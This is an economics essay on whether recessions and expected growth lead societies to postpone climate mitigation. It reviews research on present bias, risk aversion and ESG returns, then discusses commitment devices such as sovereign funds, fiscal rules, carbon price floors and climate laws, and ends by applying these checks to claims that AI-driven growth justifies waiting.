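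The IEA also blames policy for part of the fall. In China, developers of wind and solar plants can no longer be as sure of the price they will receive. In the United States, the government made permits harder to get, and a law of July 2025 brought forward the end of tax credits for wind and solar power. Economic hardship and political change were difficult to separate in September 2008 or March 2020, but in 2025 the American economy was growing and unemployment was below 5%, so a recession can't explain these changes. Voters' anger about earlier inflation may have helped to elect the government that made them, but that government had also opposed the subsidies on principle.

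The war in the Middle East then closed the Strait of Hormuz to most oil and gas shipments in 2026. Fear of inflation raised long-term borrowing costs, which hurts wind and solar, but expensive fuel also makes them more attractive. The Philippines imported three times as many Chinese solar panels in early 2026 as a year earlier, and fifteen African countries spent more than $400 million on imported panels in three months, compared with $650 million in all of 2025. Some Asian countries may also run their coal plants for longer. About three-quarters of this year's energy investment follows from decisions that companies made before the war, so the yearly totals are not yet a good measure of its effect.

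The oil shocks of the 1970s led governments to spend far more on energy research. Public spending on it by the IEA's mostly rich members reached 0.1% of GDP in the 1980s. These countries are much richer now, but the share is far lower. Fear of running out of fuel seems to have done more to raise this long-term spending than four decades of economic growth.

### What four episodes can establish

Clean-energy investment has grown in most years since 2006, so growth in a year of recession or tight credit is weak evidence that these conditions did no harm. Investment might have grown faster without them. Solar panels and batteries became about 80% cheaper over the past decade, which could easily hide a loss of several percent in investment.

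We also cannot observe what investment would have been without the downturn. The most convincing evidence comes from comparisons within an episode, such as Spain with Italy, clean technology with software, or the months before and after Scott Brown's election, but each covers a small part of the total. In both recessions, governments and central banks in rich countries intervened on an enormous scale, so nobody has observed what happens to modern clean-energy investment in a deep world recession without stimulus or low interest rates.

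These episodes show that recessions do not always reduce spending on clean energy and that growth does not always protect the policies behind it. They reveal less about people's motives. An investor who buys a solar farm because it will earn more than a gas plant is making no sacrifice for people in 2100, and will keep buying through a recession if the income is safe. Much of the spending that survived the later shocks was of this kind. Cement kilns that capture their carbon and machines that remove carbon from the air have few customers unless a government pays or requires someone to buy, so their budgets are more likely to follow the same pattern as those for roads and foreign aid.

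## Judging how risk aversion and procrastination change with the cycle

An investor with a safe contract has good reason to keep building solar farms in a recession. Mitigation that earns its buyers no money depends more on people's patience and attitude to risk, both of which might change with the economy.

One pessimistic view is that people put off climate mitigation in a boom because they expect to be richer soon, and in a recession because money is short and the future looks dangerous. If both are true, it never seems a good time to start, and a society that plans to wait until it is richer may keep waiting even after it gets richer.

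### A model of procrastination

Economists usually represent present bias with a single number, β. Leaving out ordinary discounting, a person with present bias tries to maximize

well-being this year + β × (well-being next year + well-being the year after + …)

If β is 1, they have no present bias. If it is 0.7, everything after this year counts for 30% less.

Suppose an unpleasant job costs people 100 whenever they do it, and each year of delay loses them another 40. If they discount all future costs by 30%, doing the job next year feels like a cost of 0.7 × 140 = 98, so they wait. They would wait for any yearly loss below about 43. They sincerely expect to act next year, because today they discount next year and the year after by the same 30%, and acting sooner saves 40. But when next year comes, they again compare 98 with 100 and wait. After ten years they have lost 400 and still have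 the job to do.

O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* calls such people naive because they don't foresee that they will change their minds. Sophisticated people have the same β but do foresee this. If d is 20, a two-year delay feels like 98 and a three-year delay feels like 112. Sophisticated people would rather act now than wait three years, so they put the job off for two years at most, whereas naive people never do it.

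Procrastination does even more harm if the job gets harder. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, someone has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. Someone without present bias skips the first film. A naive person with a β of one half sees the first three and misses the best one, because each week they count the next film at half its value, so missing it seems a smaller sacrifice than missing today's.

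*Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) showed that ambitious plans can make procrastination worse. For example, suppose a homeowner with a β of 0.7 could insulate the loft for 100 and save 50 a year. They would put off a job costing 100 only if a year's delay lost them less than about 43, so they do it now. But if a builder offers a complete renovation that costs 300 and saves 120 a year, they plan to do that instead, because it is better over twenty years. They will put off a job costing 300 whenever a year's delay loses less than about 129, so they never renovate, and the loft stays uninsulated too. A government that plans to rebuild its whole energy system could neglect cheap emissions cuts in the same way, although the model doesn't show how often that happens.

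O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, found that naive people may put effort into starting a project and then never finish it.

The model of procrastination can describe governments as well as individuals. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised it in 1968 to describe generations that care about their descendants but care more about themselves, and David Laibson applied it to individuals much later. Generations can put off mitigation even if nobody lacks self-control, because each does what it prefers and leaves the next to deal with the consequences.

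### Waiting for a pay raise

People who expect to be richer next year have a sound reason to wait, because the same cost will hurt them less. Using η from the Ramsey rule, and supposing that income grows by g over the year, someone without present bias will wait if

d < 100 × ((1 + g)^η − 1)

The next table sets η at 2 and shows when different people would put off the job that costs 100:

| Present bias | Expected rise in income | They wait if a year's delay loses less than |
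| --- | --- | --- |
| none | none | 0 |
| none | 2% | 4 |
| none | 20% | 44 |
| β = 0.7 | none | 43 |
| β = 0.7 | 2% | 49 |

Someone who expects a 20% raise and someone with a present-bias factor (β) of 0.7 behave almost identically this year. But 2% growth justifies a country's waiting only if a year's delay adds less than about 4% to the cost. A country that waits when the delay adds 20% or 30% is using growth as an excuse.

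An experiment in Reykjavik suggests that researchers do confuse the two motives. In *Compensated Discount Functions*, Ambrus, Ásgeirsdóttir and colleagues (2015) asked 116 people to choose between money in a week and larger sums one or two years later, and had access to the participants' tax records. The whole group seemed to have present bias, with a β of 0.89. But β was 0.97, statistically indistinguishable from 1, for the 31 people whose incomes stayed stable over the next two years. It was 0.79 for people whose incomes rose in the first year and then leveled off.

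Ambrus and colleagues then offered later payments that people would receive only if their income had hardly changed, and corrected for how likely each person thought that was. The average β was again indistinguishable from 1. The groups were small, and the correction changed β significantly on only one of the two tests used. Nobody could get money on the spot, so the experiment may have missed the strongest temptation. But it shows that some apparent procrastinators may simply expect to be better off later.

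When people finish a task doesn't settle whether they are present-biased. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019) considers tasks whose difficulty varies unpredictably from day to day, so a sensible person might wait for an easier day. In one example, a person without present bias and a person with a β of 0.7 face different distributions of difficulty and finish at almost exactly the same times. In another, the person has no present bias, but researchers who assume the wrong distribution would estimate a β between 0.56 and 0.82.

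Heidhues and Strack show that present bias is easier to identify with data on how much people would pay, at each stage, to avoid doing the task. As a deadline approaches, someone waiting for an easier day has fewer chances left, so the value of waiting falls quickly. It falls more slowly for someone with present bias. In the paper's example, though, five periods of such data revealed almost nothing about β, the present-bias parameter, while twenty were enough to estimate it.

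A simpler check is whether people keep to the date they set. Someone waiting for a raise will change the date only if they learn something new, while a naive procrastinator keeps postponing it without learning anything new. By this test, the wide gap between climate pledges and current policies may be a sign of procrastination. But governments may have made some of those pledges without expecting to keep them, which is a different fault.

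### Whether recessions make people impatient

American households seem to have become less patient after 2008. *Did households' time preference change due to the Great Recession?* (Hong and Hanna, 2016) used a national survey that asks people which time period matters most when they plan their saving and spending. The answers were fairly stable from 1992, but people gave shorter periods in 2010 and 2013. The change remained after Hong and Hanna controlled for differences between households.

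This is weak evidence about patience, however, because a person who fears losing their job has to think about next month, no matter how much they care about the next decade. An earlier article, *Financial Planning Horizon* (2014), raised the same doubt. Answers to the survey question may reflect people's circumstances, although many researchers had assumed that they measure patience.

Researchers can also ask people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, but the economy affects those answers too. Krupka and Stephens (2013), in *The stability of measured time preferences*, followed households in the 1970s and found that their apparent discount rates changed with inflation and income. If prices are rising by 10% a year, even a perfectly patient person needs $110 next year to buy what $100 buys today. Krupka and Stephens concluded that such questions measure the interest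 rate a household faces more than its impatience.

Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, found hardly any change in people's impatience between 2007 and 2008. They asked low-income people at a tax-help center in Boston to choose between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner, and some participants received the money they chose. Average impatience and present bias were the same in both years, based on 1,446 usable sets of answers. Some of the 203 people who gave usable answers twice changed their choices, but these changes were unrelated to changes in their income or employment. The second round took place during the 2008 tax season, before the worst of the financial crisis, so the study doesn't show how a deep recession affects impatience.

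The World Bank's *How stable are time preferences* contrasts this result with a study of 1,017 households by Mark Dean and Anja Sautmann, in which people's choices did vary. Ambrus and colleagues describe that study as evidence that people's choices change with their finances. They also describe research by Leandro Carvalho and others on poor people before and after payday. Before payday, people showed more present bias when choosing between sums of money, but not when choosing between other things. This suggests they were short of cash rather than less patient than usual.

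A loss of income may itself affect patience. In *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates*, Johannes Haushofer and Ernst Fehr gave people an income in a laboratory and then changed it. People whose income fell became more impatient, even though nobody needed the money for food or rent. This is the clearest evidence that a recession could reduce patience itself, although losing part of an experimental payment is very different from losing a job.

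During the pandemic, by contrast, people seem to have become more patient when conditions worsened. In *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, Goossens and Knoef (2025) surveyed 2,020 Dutch people in March 2020 and 246 of them again that December. They compared each day's answers with that day's change in the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital. On days when the number was rising fast, people were more patient, less present-biased and more risk-averse. A very large rise, of 73 percentage points, was associated with a fall in the typical discount rate from 2.3% to 0.8%. An earlier version of the study, *COVID‐19 Crisis*, reported a similar fall, from 4.3% to 2.6%.

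The Dutch result is less solid than it looks. Most people answered only once, so the daily comparison is mainly between different people. Everyone who answered on a given day also faced the same hospital figure, so the comparison rests on only about fifty separate days, not the much larger number of answers. Average preferences were the same in March and December, and answers to simpler questions showed no change.

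*COVID‐19 and economic preferences* (2022) found that taxi drivers in Lima also became more patient between a survey before the pandemic and one nearly a year into it. But the drivers became more willing to take risks, whereas the Dutch became less willing. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, found that the same person's discounting varies systematically across repeated measurements. So patience probably isn't fixed, but these studies don't show that it reliably falls in bad times. A shortage of money explains more of what people do in a recession than a change in how much they care about the future does.

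### Risk-taking after a crash

Investors demand a higher return for holding shares in recessions than in booms, and many economic models explain this by assuming that risk aversion rises in bad times. That assumption is hard to check with market data, because a crash also makes people poorer and changes their expectations.

Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, tried to isolate the psychological effect. At a trade fair, they showed financial professionals an invented chart of either a booming or a crashing stock market and asked how they would invest. The professionals then received 200 Swiss francs to divide between a safe account and a risky investment with known odds. Those shown a boom put 58% into the risky investment, while those shown a crash put in 45%. The crash group was also more fearful. In a second experiment, people took fewer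 risks when they expected painful electric shocks than when they expected mild ones.

Other researchers have failed to reproduce the effect of the charts outside finance. Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann (2018), in *Countercyclical risk aversion*, tried the method with students and found no effect on investment and no consistent emotional reaction. Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *On the priming of risk preferences*, ran four online experiments with 1,939 people. The first closely copied the original, and the others used prompts meant to provoke stronger feelings. None of the prompts had a systematic effect on risk-taking, even when they changed people's mood. People who felt better in general took more risks, but fear did not explain their choices.

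Alempaki and colleagues suggest that the original result may have been a fluke or an overestimate, or may apply only to professionals. Their own participants could win no more than about $5 in the first experiment and may have paid less attention than people at a trade fair. But the students in the other failed attempt played for larger sums. Merely thinking about a crash probably has little effect on most people. An effect on professionals would still matter, because they decide where a lot of money goes.

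Living through a crash seems to increase risk aversion more than looking at a chart of one. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales surveyed customers of an Italian bank in 2007 and again in 2009, and asked what sure sum they would accept in place of a hypothetical gamble. After the crisis, people would accept a smaller sum. Cohn and colleagues point out that the customers' wealth and expectations could have changed too, and Guiso and his colleagues had to allow for this with imperfect data.

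Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found that people who had lived through poor stock returns early in life took fewer financial risks even decades later. These people were also more pessimistic about future returns, so some of their caution may come from their expectations rather than a dislike of risk.

*Risk-Taking and Asymmetric Learning in Boom and Bust Markets* (Kieren, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2023) reports a test of this in an experiment where the researchers knew the true odds. People who learned about an investment during a simulated bust gave more weight to bad outcomes and became more pessimistic than people who saw the same information during a boom, and they then took less risk. Cohn and colleagues, by contrast, had found no change in expectations.

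Only the finding that people take less financial risk after a real crash has held up. Researchers still disagree about how much of this is due to fear and how much to pessimism.

### Insurance and new projects

If risk aversion does rise in a recession, it could help or hurt mitigation. People who dislike risk will pay more to prevent a catastrophe, but they will also avoid a new technology that might fail.

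In the standard model, η measures risk aversion too. Because an extra dollar matters less to a richer person, a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. Take someone with wealth of 100 who has a 10% chance of losing half of it. The average loss is 5. If η is 2, the sure amount they would find just as good is 1 divided by the average of 1/wealth:

1 / (0.9/100 + 0.1/50) = 90.9

They would therefore pay up to 9.1 to remove the danger. Now let the same person put 10 into a project that has an even chance of returning 25 or nothing. On average it gains 2.5. Here is how the two choices change with η:

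| | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most they would pay to remove the danger | 6.7 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| What the risky project is worth to them | 1.7 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

With η at 4, this person pays far more for protection and rejects the project. The changes researchers have measured are much smaller than the differences between these columns. In the Dutch study by Goossens and Knoef, risk aversion rose from 1.69 to 1.77 alongside a very large rise in hospital admissions. That increase would raise the most they would pay for protection from 8.3 to 8.5.

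The insurance argument for climate policy also depends on damage being worst when people are poor. Dietz, Gollier and Kessler estimated instead that mitigation brings the largest benefits in futures where people are rich. If they are right, greater risk aversion adds little to the case for cutting emissions, except as protection against disasters severe enough to make the world poor.

The two effects also depend on different people. An investor acting alone can protect their own money by avoiding an untested carbon-capture plant, but insuring the world against a collapsing ice sheet requires governments to act. In a recession, the discouraging effect on new projects is therefore likely to appear first. It should be weaker for an ordinary wind farm with a guaranteed price, which a nervous investor may even prefer.

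### Socially responsible shares

Some investors choose companies partly for their social or environmental record, and may accept a lower return in exchange. If they can afford this more easily in good times, demand for these companies' shares should rise in booms and fall in recessions.

Bansal, Wu and Yaron (2018), in *Is Socially Responsible Investing A Luxury Good?*, tested this with American shares from 1993 to 2013. They compared the tenth of companies rated best on matters such as pollution, working conditions and human rights with the tenth rated worst. After removing the part of each group's return that four common market patterns could explain, they found that the best-rated companies did better by about 0.24% a month, or 3% a year, in good times, but did worse in recessions.

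The two groups had similar profits, which suggests that demand for the shares had changed. When companies announced something socially responsible, their shares rose by an extra 0.09% the next day in good times but fell by 0.06% in bad times. The published version, *Socially Responsible Investing in Good and Bad Times* (2022), reaches the same overall conclusion with more data.

The comparison with luxury goods is less convincing. The gap in returns correlated almost as strongly with spending on everyday goods such as food (0.45) as with spending on jewelry and watches (0.53). The period also included only two American recessions, and the ratings covered much more than the climate.

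Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor explain how green shares can do well for a time even if investors expect them to earn less in the long run. If more people want the shares, the price rises and existing owners gain. The same can happen if customers start to prefer green products, so good returns in a boom need not come from investors' generosity. In their account, shifts in investors' tastes also move investment from polluting companies to greener ones. But buying an existing share gives the company no money directly, so this evidence is about willingness to pay for a good cause and only indirectly about mitigation.

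### "Later" in booms and "not now" in recessions

Expecting to be richer is a better reason for waiting in a recession than in a boom. Suppose income normally grows by 2% a year. If a recession has pushed it 5% below trend and people expect it to recover within a year, they expect their income to rise by about 7%. With η at 2, waiting then makes sense if a year's delay adds less than about 15% to the cost, compared with 4% in a normal year. If income doesn't return to trend, which Cerra and Saxena found is often the case after crises, the limit stays at 4%.

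If a boom has lifted income 5% above trend and people expect it to return to normal, they expect to be about 3% poorer next year. They should therefore mitigate now unless waiting would cut the cost by about 6%. The boom is a reason to wait only if people expect it to continue.

Surveys that Kieren and colleagues cite found investors more optimistic in booms and less so in recessions, and professional forecasters also become too optimistic after a run of good years. In the Icelandic experiment, people with rising incomes seemed most eager to have money now. But none of these studies recorded whether people in a boom put off a costly job they had planned. How people and firms use their money in good times suggests that they may not put such things off, since investors favor socially responsible shares and American firms usually spend more on research.

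There is better evidence that people put off long-term concerns in a downturn. After 2008, American households planned over shorter periods, Italian bank customers became more cautious, and socially responsible shares underperformed. Governments and firms also cut long-term spending, partly because they couldn't borrow. But this may not happen in every downturn, because Dutch people and Peruvian taxi drivers seem to have become more patient during the very deep pandemic recession.

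## Making postponed spending certain to happen

Suppose a government wants to have $1 trillion for mitigation in thirty years. To be sure the money will exist, it has to set aside

$1 trillion / (1 + r)^30

where r is the yearly return after inflation. At 2% that is about $552 billion today, and at 1% it is $742 billion. The government could also pay in installments of about $25 billion a year at 2%. If it starts ten years late, the installments rise to about $41 billion.

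A proposal that sets no money aside depends on later governments choosing to pay. Growth would make it easier for them to pay, but no one would be obliged to. After thirty years of income growing 2% a year, $1 trillion would be a 45% smaller share of income.

Saving in advance carries risks too. If the government deposits $552 billion and earns only 1%, it ends up about a quarter short. The fund also guarantees only a sum of money, and emissions cuts may cost more by the time it is spent.

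### Sovereign funds

Norway has the best record of saving for later. It has put oil revenue into a state fund since 1996, and the fund is now worth about $2 trillion. Since 2001, governments have aimed to spend no more in an average year than the fund's expected real return, which they estimated at 4% at first and at 3% since 2017. This limit is only a guideline, but parties of left and right have largely kept to it.

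Ireland tried something closer to the $1 trillion example. In 2001 it set up a fund for future pensions, with yearly payments of 1% of national income and a legal ban on withdrawals before 2025. Neither the fund's purpose nor the ban protected the money when Ireland's banks collapsed. Parliament changed the law, and the government put about €20.7 billion of the fund into two banks.

In 2024 Ireland created a fund for infrastructure, climate and nature that is due to receive €2 billion a year until 2030. The government can draw on it to maintain public investment in a downturn, which is when the ratchet causes harm in developing countries. The fund has not yet faced a deep recession.

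### Budget rules that shield investment

Most governments have no such savings and pay for long-term spending out of the yearly budget. Many also have a rule that limits the deficit. A rigid rule counts spending on a power line the same way as spending on a pay raise, so a government short of money can comply by cancelling the power line. A flexible rule has at least one of three features: it exempts investment, it adjusts the limit for the state of the economy, or it has an escape clause for emergencies.

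Ardanaz, Cavallo and colleagues (2019), in *Growth friendly fiscal rules?*, examined 299 episodes between 1990 and 2018 in which one of 75 countries reduced its deficit by at least 2% of GDP over two years. Leaving out the control variables, their main result is

change in public investment = −9.1% + 7.4% if the country has a flexible rule

Investment therefore fell by about 9% without a flexible rule and by 1.7% with one, and the smaller fall is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rigid rules protected investment no better than having no rule. The published version of the study came out in 2021, and the Inter-American Development Bank's *Can the Design of Fiscal Rules Help to Protect Productive Public Investment* summarizes its estimates as 10% and less than 2%.

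Countries choose their own fiscal rules, so those that adopted flexible ones may already have cared more about investment. The result held after attempts to correct for this, but evidence from Europe is less clear. Jürgens (2022), in *The effects of fiscal rules on public investment over the cycle*, used data from 23 EU countries and concluded that rigid rules reduce investment, mostly in downturns. She estimates that in downturns, rigid rules reduce investment by 3.9% and flexible ones by 3.4%. Only the first estimate is statistically significant, but the two are too close to show that flexibility made the difference.

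Protecting investment may also make deficit reduction less harmful to the economy. Ardanaz, Cavallo and colleagues (2021) found in *Output effects of fiscal consolidations* that reducing the deficit by 1% of GDP lowered output by 0.7% within three years where governments cut investment hardest, and raised output by about 0.9% where they protected investment most. Governments in less trouble probably find it easier to protect investment, so that protection may not explain the whole difference.

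These rules are poorly targeted at mitigation. A rule that exempts investment protects spending on motorways and unneeded airports as well as power grids, and it may leave out subsidies for heat pumps, which many budgets count as current spending. It also gives governments a reason to relabel other spending as investment, so EconPol's *Public Investments* recommends defining investment narrowly and allowing borrowing only for investment that adds to the capital stock.

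The EU's 2024 fiscal rules do not exempt investment. They give a government seven years rather than four to reduce its deficit if it maintains investment and meets other conditions, according to Bruegel's *How do new EU fiscal rules protect public investment* (2025). In July 2025 EU ministers used an escape clause to let 15 countries spend more on defense, but climate spending has no equivalent.

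### Germany's special fund

Germany's recent experience shows how a government can follow a rule and still undo much of its effect. In 2025 it changed its constitution to allow €500 billion of borrowing for additional investment in infrastructure and climate neutrality. Unlike a savings fund, this borrowing leaves later taxpayers with debt, but they should also inherit better railways and power grids.

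Suppose a government normally invests 40 a year from its ordinary budget. It borrows an extra 30 for a special fund and invests all of it, but cuts investment from the ordinary budget to 20. Total investment rises by only 10, to 50, so two-thirds of the new debt has in effect paid for something other than additional investment.

Höslinger and Lay (2026), in *Monitoring der Investitionen des Bundes*, estimate that this happened to nearly two-thirds of the fund's federal borrowing, or three-quarters with a different benchmark. The finance ministry replied that new projects take time to start. But ministries usually spend late in the year, and when Höslinger and Lay allowed for this, the share was still above half in the first half of 2026. In the first quarter, the ordinary budget invested €5 billion, against the €8.7 billion they would have expected. Bad weather may explain some of that gap,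 but the government also plans to reduce investment in the ordinary budget through 2030, even before adjusting for inflation.

*Germany’s 2027 budget plans fall short on climate fairness, future-oriented investments* (Wehrmann, 2026) reports that Germany's separate climate fund will grow to almost €40 billion in 2027, but that a think tank found its focus moving from investment to relief on energy bills. A fund set aside for climate can therefore grow while paying for less mitigation.

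### Carbon price floors

If firms believe the carbon price will rise, they will expect waiting to be expensive. A price floor stops the price from collapsing in a recession, as the EU's carbon price did after 2008.

Britain introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013. The stations paid a tax on top of the EU carbon price, and the government planned for the combined price to reach £30 a ton by 2020 and £70 by 2030. A year later it announced that it would freeze the tax at £18 a ton, because British firms were paying so much more than their competitors abroad. Even so, the tax helped reduce coal's share of British electricity from about 40% in 2012 to about 2% in 2020.

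California does not sell allowances below a minimum price, which started at $10 a ton in 2012 and rises each year by 5% plus inflation. At one auction in 2016, buyers took only about a tenth of the allowances on offer, and the state held back the rest. In September 2025, the state extended the program to 2045. This floor has lasted better than Britain's, perhaps because it started low and rises by formula.

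### The EU's market stability reserve

The EU chose to control the number of allowances instead of the price. Since 2019, its market stability reserve has withheld allowances from auctions when firms hold too many and released allowances when firms hold too few. If firms hold 1.2 billion spare allowances, the reserve takes in 24%, or 288 million, over the following year. Since 2023, the EU has cancelled allowances in the reserve above a set threshold, so emissions avoided in a recession are less likely to occur later instead.

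The EU has cancelled more than 3 billion allowances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). That is about three years of emissions from the sites in the market. But in 2026, with energy prices high, the European Commission proposed to stop cancelling them. In October, governments and the European Parliament agreed to keep cancelling allowances but to raise the threshold above which allowances are cancelled from 400 million to 700 million, which spares up to 300 million.

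The Commission proposed larger changes in July, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026). The reserve would take in 12% of the surplus instead of 24%, and the cap on emissions would fall more slowly. Under the rate set for 2028 onward, the cap would fall each year by 4.4% of a fixed historical amount, or 44% over ten years. The proposal would reduce that rate to 3.7% a year for 2031 to 2035 and 1.7% a year for 2036 to 2040, or 27% over the ten years. Industry could then emit well into the 2040s, according to Makuch's *EU loosens carbon market rules to let industry pollute for longer* (2026).

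The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026) reports that in November, governments and Parliament also agreed in principle to give energy-intensive industries about 121 million extra free allowances by 2030. Free allowances don't raise the cap by themselves, but they reduce what a firm pays.

The EU's second carbon market, for buildings and road transport, is due to start in 2028, a year later than planned. The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026) reports that the market's reserve will release 40 million allowances instead of 20 million when the price passes €45 a ton. The EU has kept its existing carbon market through two recessions and an energy crisis, but in 2026 it worked mainly to limit price increases.

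### A price that follows the business cycle

It can be good policy to ease climate measures somewhat in hard times. In a 2012 article in the *Review of Economic Dynamics*, the economist Garth Heutel added carbon emissions to a standard model of the business cycle. He found that the best carbon tax rises in booms and falls in recessions.

In his model, a boom makes people richer, so they want a cleaner environment, which is a reason to emit less. But cutting emissions also costs more in a boom, because the resources it uses could produce more elsewhere. The cost effect is larger, so the best policy lets emissions rise in booms and fall in recessions, though by less than they would without any policy.

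A recession lowers only the carbon price under a fixed cap and only emissions under a fixed tax. Heutel's best policy lies between these, lowering both the tax and the cap somewhat during a recession. A stability reserve or a price floor moves a carbon market toward that policy.

This is compatible with a firm long-run path if the adjustment is small and temporary. A government could commit to a rule such as

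price = planned price × (1 + k × gap between output and its trend)

Suppose the planned price is $100 and, purely for illustration, k is 1. The price is then $96 when output is 4% below trend and $104 when output is 4% above trend, and it still averages $100 over the cycle. A firm choosing a plant that will run for thirty years would hardly notice these changes, whereas suspending the policy until the economy recovers is a much bigger change.

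Measuring the trend is the hard part. Pérez and Benages (2023), in *Public Investment, Deficit and Public Debt in Spain, 1995–2022*, note that nobody can observe the output gap and that estimates of it are disputed. The rule also needs an end date for each discount. Otherwise, if output never returned to its old trend after a crisis, a government that kept comparing the two would give the discount forever.

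### Long contracts for clean power

Britain gives many wind and solar farms a contract for difference. If the agreed price is £80 per MWh and the market price is £50, a state-owned company pays the owner £30. If the market price is £120, the owner pays back £40. In its 2025 auction round, the government lengthened contracts for new wind and solar farms from fifteen years to twenty.

A signed contract is harder to undo than a subsidy that a minister can change by decree. But even the right to sue does not guarantee prompt payment. After Spain cut its guaranteed prices for existing plants, international tribunals awarded foreign investors more than €1 billion in compensation, which Spain has resisted paying.

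A contract also binds only the people who signed it. In August 2025, the US government ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island that was about 80% complete and had contracts to sell its power to two states. A judge let work resume a month later.

Similar contracts can cover mitigation that has few private customers. In 2024 Germany promised 15 industrial companies a total of up to €2.8 billion over 15 years to pay the extra cost of cleaner production.

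### Whether patient investors help

Long contracts also need investors willing to wait. In Ushchev and Wolff's model, green investment earns less than ordinary investment but makes a climate disaster less likely for everyone. Patient investors care more about that future disaster, so they put a larger share of their money into green assets.

Data from the European Central Bank fit this prediction. In mid-2025, the parts of the euro-area economy that held more long-term debt also tended to hold more green and similarly labeled debt. But this is a correlation across four broad sectors and five kinds of financial firm, and Ushchev and Wolff say it is not a formal test. Money market funds hold short-term debt and green bonds usually run for several years, so these funds could own few green bonds however patient their customers were.

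The model also predicts that larger economies invest more in mitigation because they receive a larger share of the benefit. The evidence for this is weak too. If the prediction is right, a joint commitment by several countries should be easier to keep than separate national promises.

### Climate laws with interim targets

A distant target alone suits people with present bias, because each government can leave the work to the next. Interim targets give each government a deadline. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires limits on emissions for successive five-year periods. Parliament sets each limit about twelve years ahead, and an independent committee reports on progress. Britain met the first three limits, with some help from the financial crisis and the pandemic. In October 2025, the opposition Conservatives promised to repeal the act.

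In 2021, Germany's constitutional court found that the country's climate law left too many emissions cuts until after 2030 and so threatened the future freedom of young people. The government responded with stricter targets, but in 2024 it weakened the yearly limits for individual sectors such as transport.

In December 2025, New Zealand's parliament lowered its 2050 target for cutting methane from farming and waste from 24–47% to 14–24%. The EU has a target of cutting net emissions by 90% by 2040, but governments may use foreign carbon credits for up to 5 percentage points of it. Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reports that a leaked compromise on the carbon market includes further concessions on credits, and that environmental groups warn these could undermine the target.

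### A checklist for deferral proposals

1. Date: When will the postponed mitigation start and finish, and what must happen before the next election?
2. Trigger: What starts it? If the trigger is a level of income or unemployment, there should also be a latest date, because the economy may take many years to reach that level.
3. Money: How much has someone set aside, and what would it take to spend it on something else? If nobody has set anything aside, which future tax will pay?
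4. Who is bound: Who loses money or can go to court if the mitigation doesn't happen, and who has the power to change the terms?

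## Applying the checks to growth expected from AI

Some technology executives expect artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up economic growth and make clean technology cheaper, and the argument for waiting depends on both. For now, AI also adds to emissions because the data centers that run it use a lot of electricity.

### What Schmidt and Huang claimed

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told an AI summit in Washington in October 2024 that AI's energy needs would overwhelm any attempt to limit them. He would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", according to Business Insider's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt says we should go all in* (2024). He expected climate goals to fail anyway "because we're not organized to do it".

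Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In a September 2026 interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, he predicted that in four or five years people would use "a lot more fossil fuel". He added that anyone who wants to turn a corner on climate change should "lean into AI", according to Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026). In a Chinese transcript from the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), he compares this to surgery, which hurts before it helps. He argues that AI's profits are drawing more money into nuclear, solar and storage than government subsidies ever could.

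Schmidt was betting that AI would produce a solution, while Huang thinks demand for AI will fund one. Both accept higher emissions now in exchange for later benefits that nobody is obliged to deliver, so the checks on deferral apply to their arguments too, even though neither told governments to postpone cutting emissions.

### Growth forecasts and growth so far

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, March 2026) surveyed five groups: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with a record of accuracy, and the general public. In each group, the median forecast for US economic growth was 2.5% a year. Governments and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

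The survey also asked about growth if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The experts expected about 4% a year, and the economists alone expected 3.5%. The American economy would be 1.5 times its present size by 2050 with annual growth of 1.7%, and 2.6 times with 4%.

AI's rapid progress since the survey does not settle how fast the economy will grow, because the experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. At the other extreme, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate a roughly 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can replace most human labor.

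So far, AI has affected the economy mainly through companies' spending on it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centers has raised US output by about 0.3%. The effect is small because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying stock market boom, the estimated gain is about 0.6%.

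These gains raise the level of output once, whereas the survey's 2.5% growth rate compounds every year. Lasting growth has to come from productivity, and Furman calls the signs of a productivity gain debatable and not large. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also found only a small effect so far. A small early effect is weak evidence against later gains, since important technologies have often taken decades to change an economy.

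The survey covers only the United States, but much of the worst climate damage will occur in poorer countries. Karger and colleagues cite a warning by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could concentrate profits in rich countries and close off the routes by which poor countries have grown. If they are right, AI could raise average world income without protecting the people most exposed to warming.

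### What faster growth does to the discount rate

Suppose AI raises growth per person worldwide from 2% to 3% for a century. Under the Ramsey rule, with δ at 1.5% and η at 2, the discount rate rises from 5.5% to 7.5%, so future damage counts for less.

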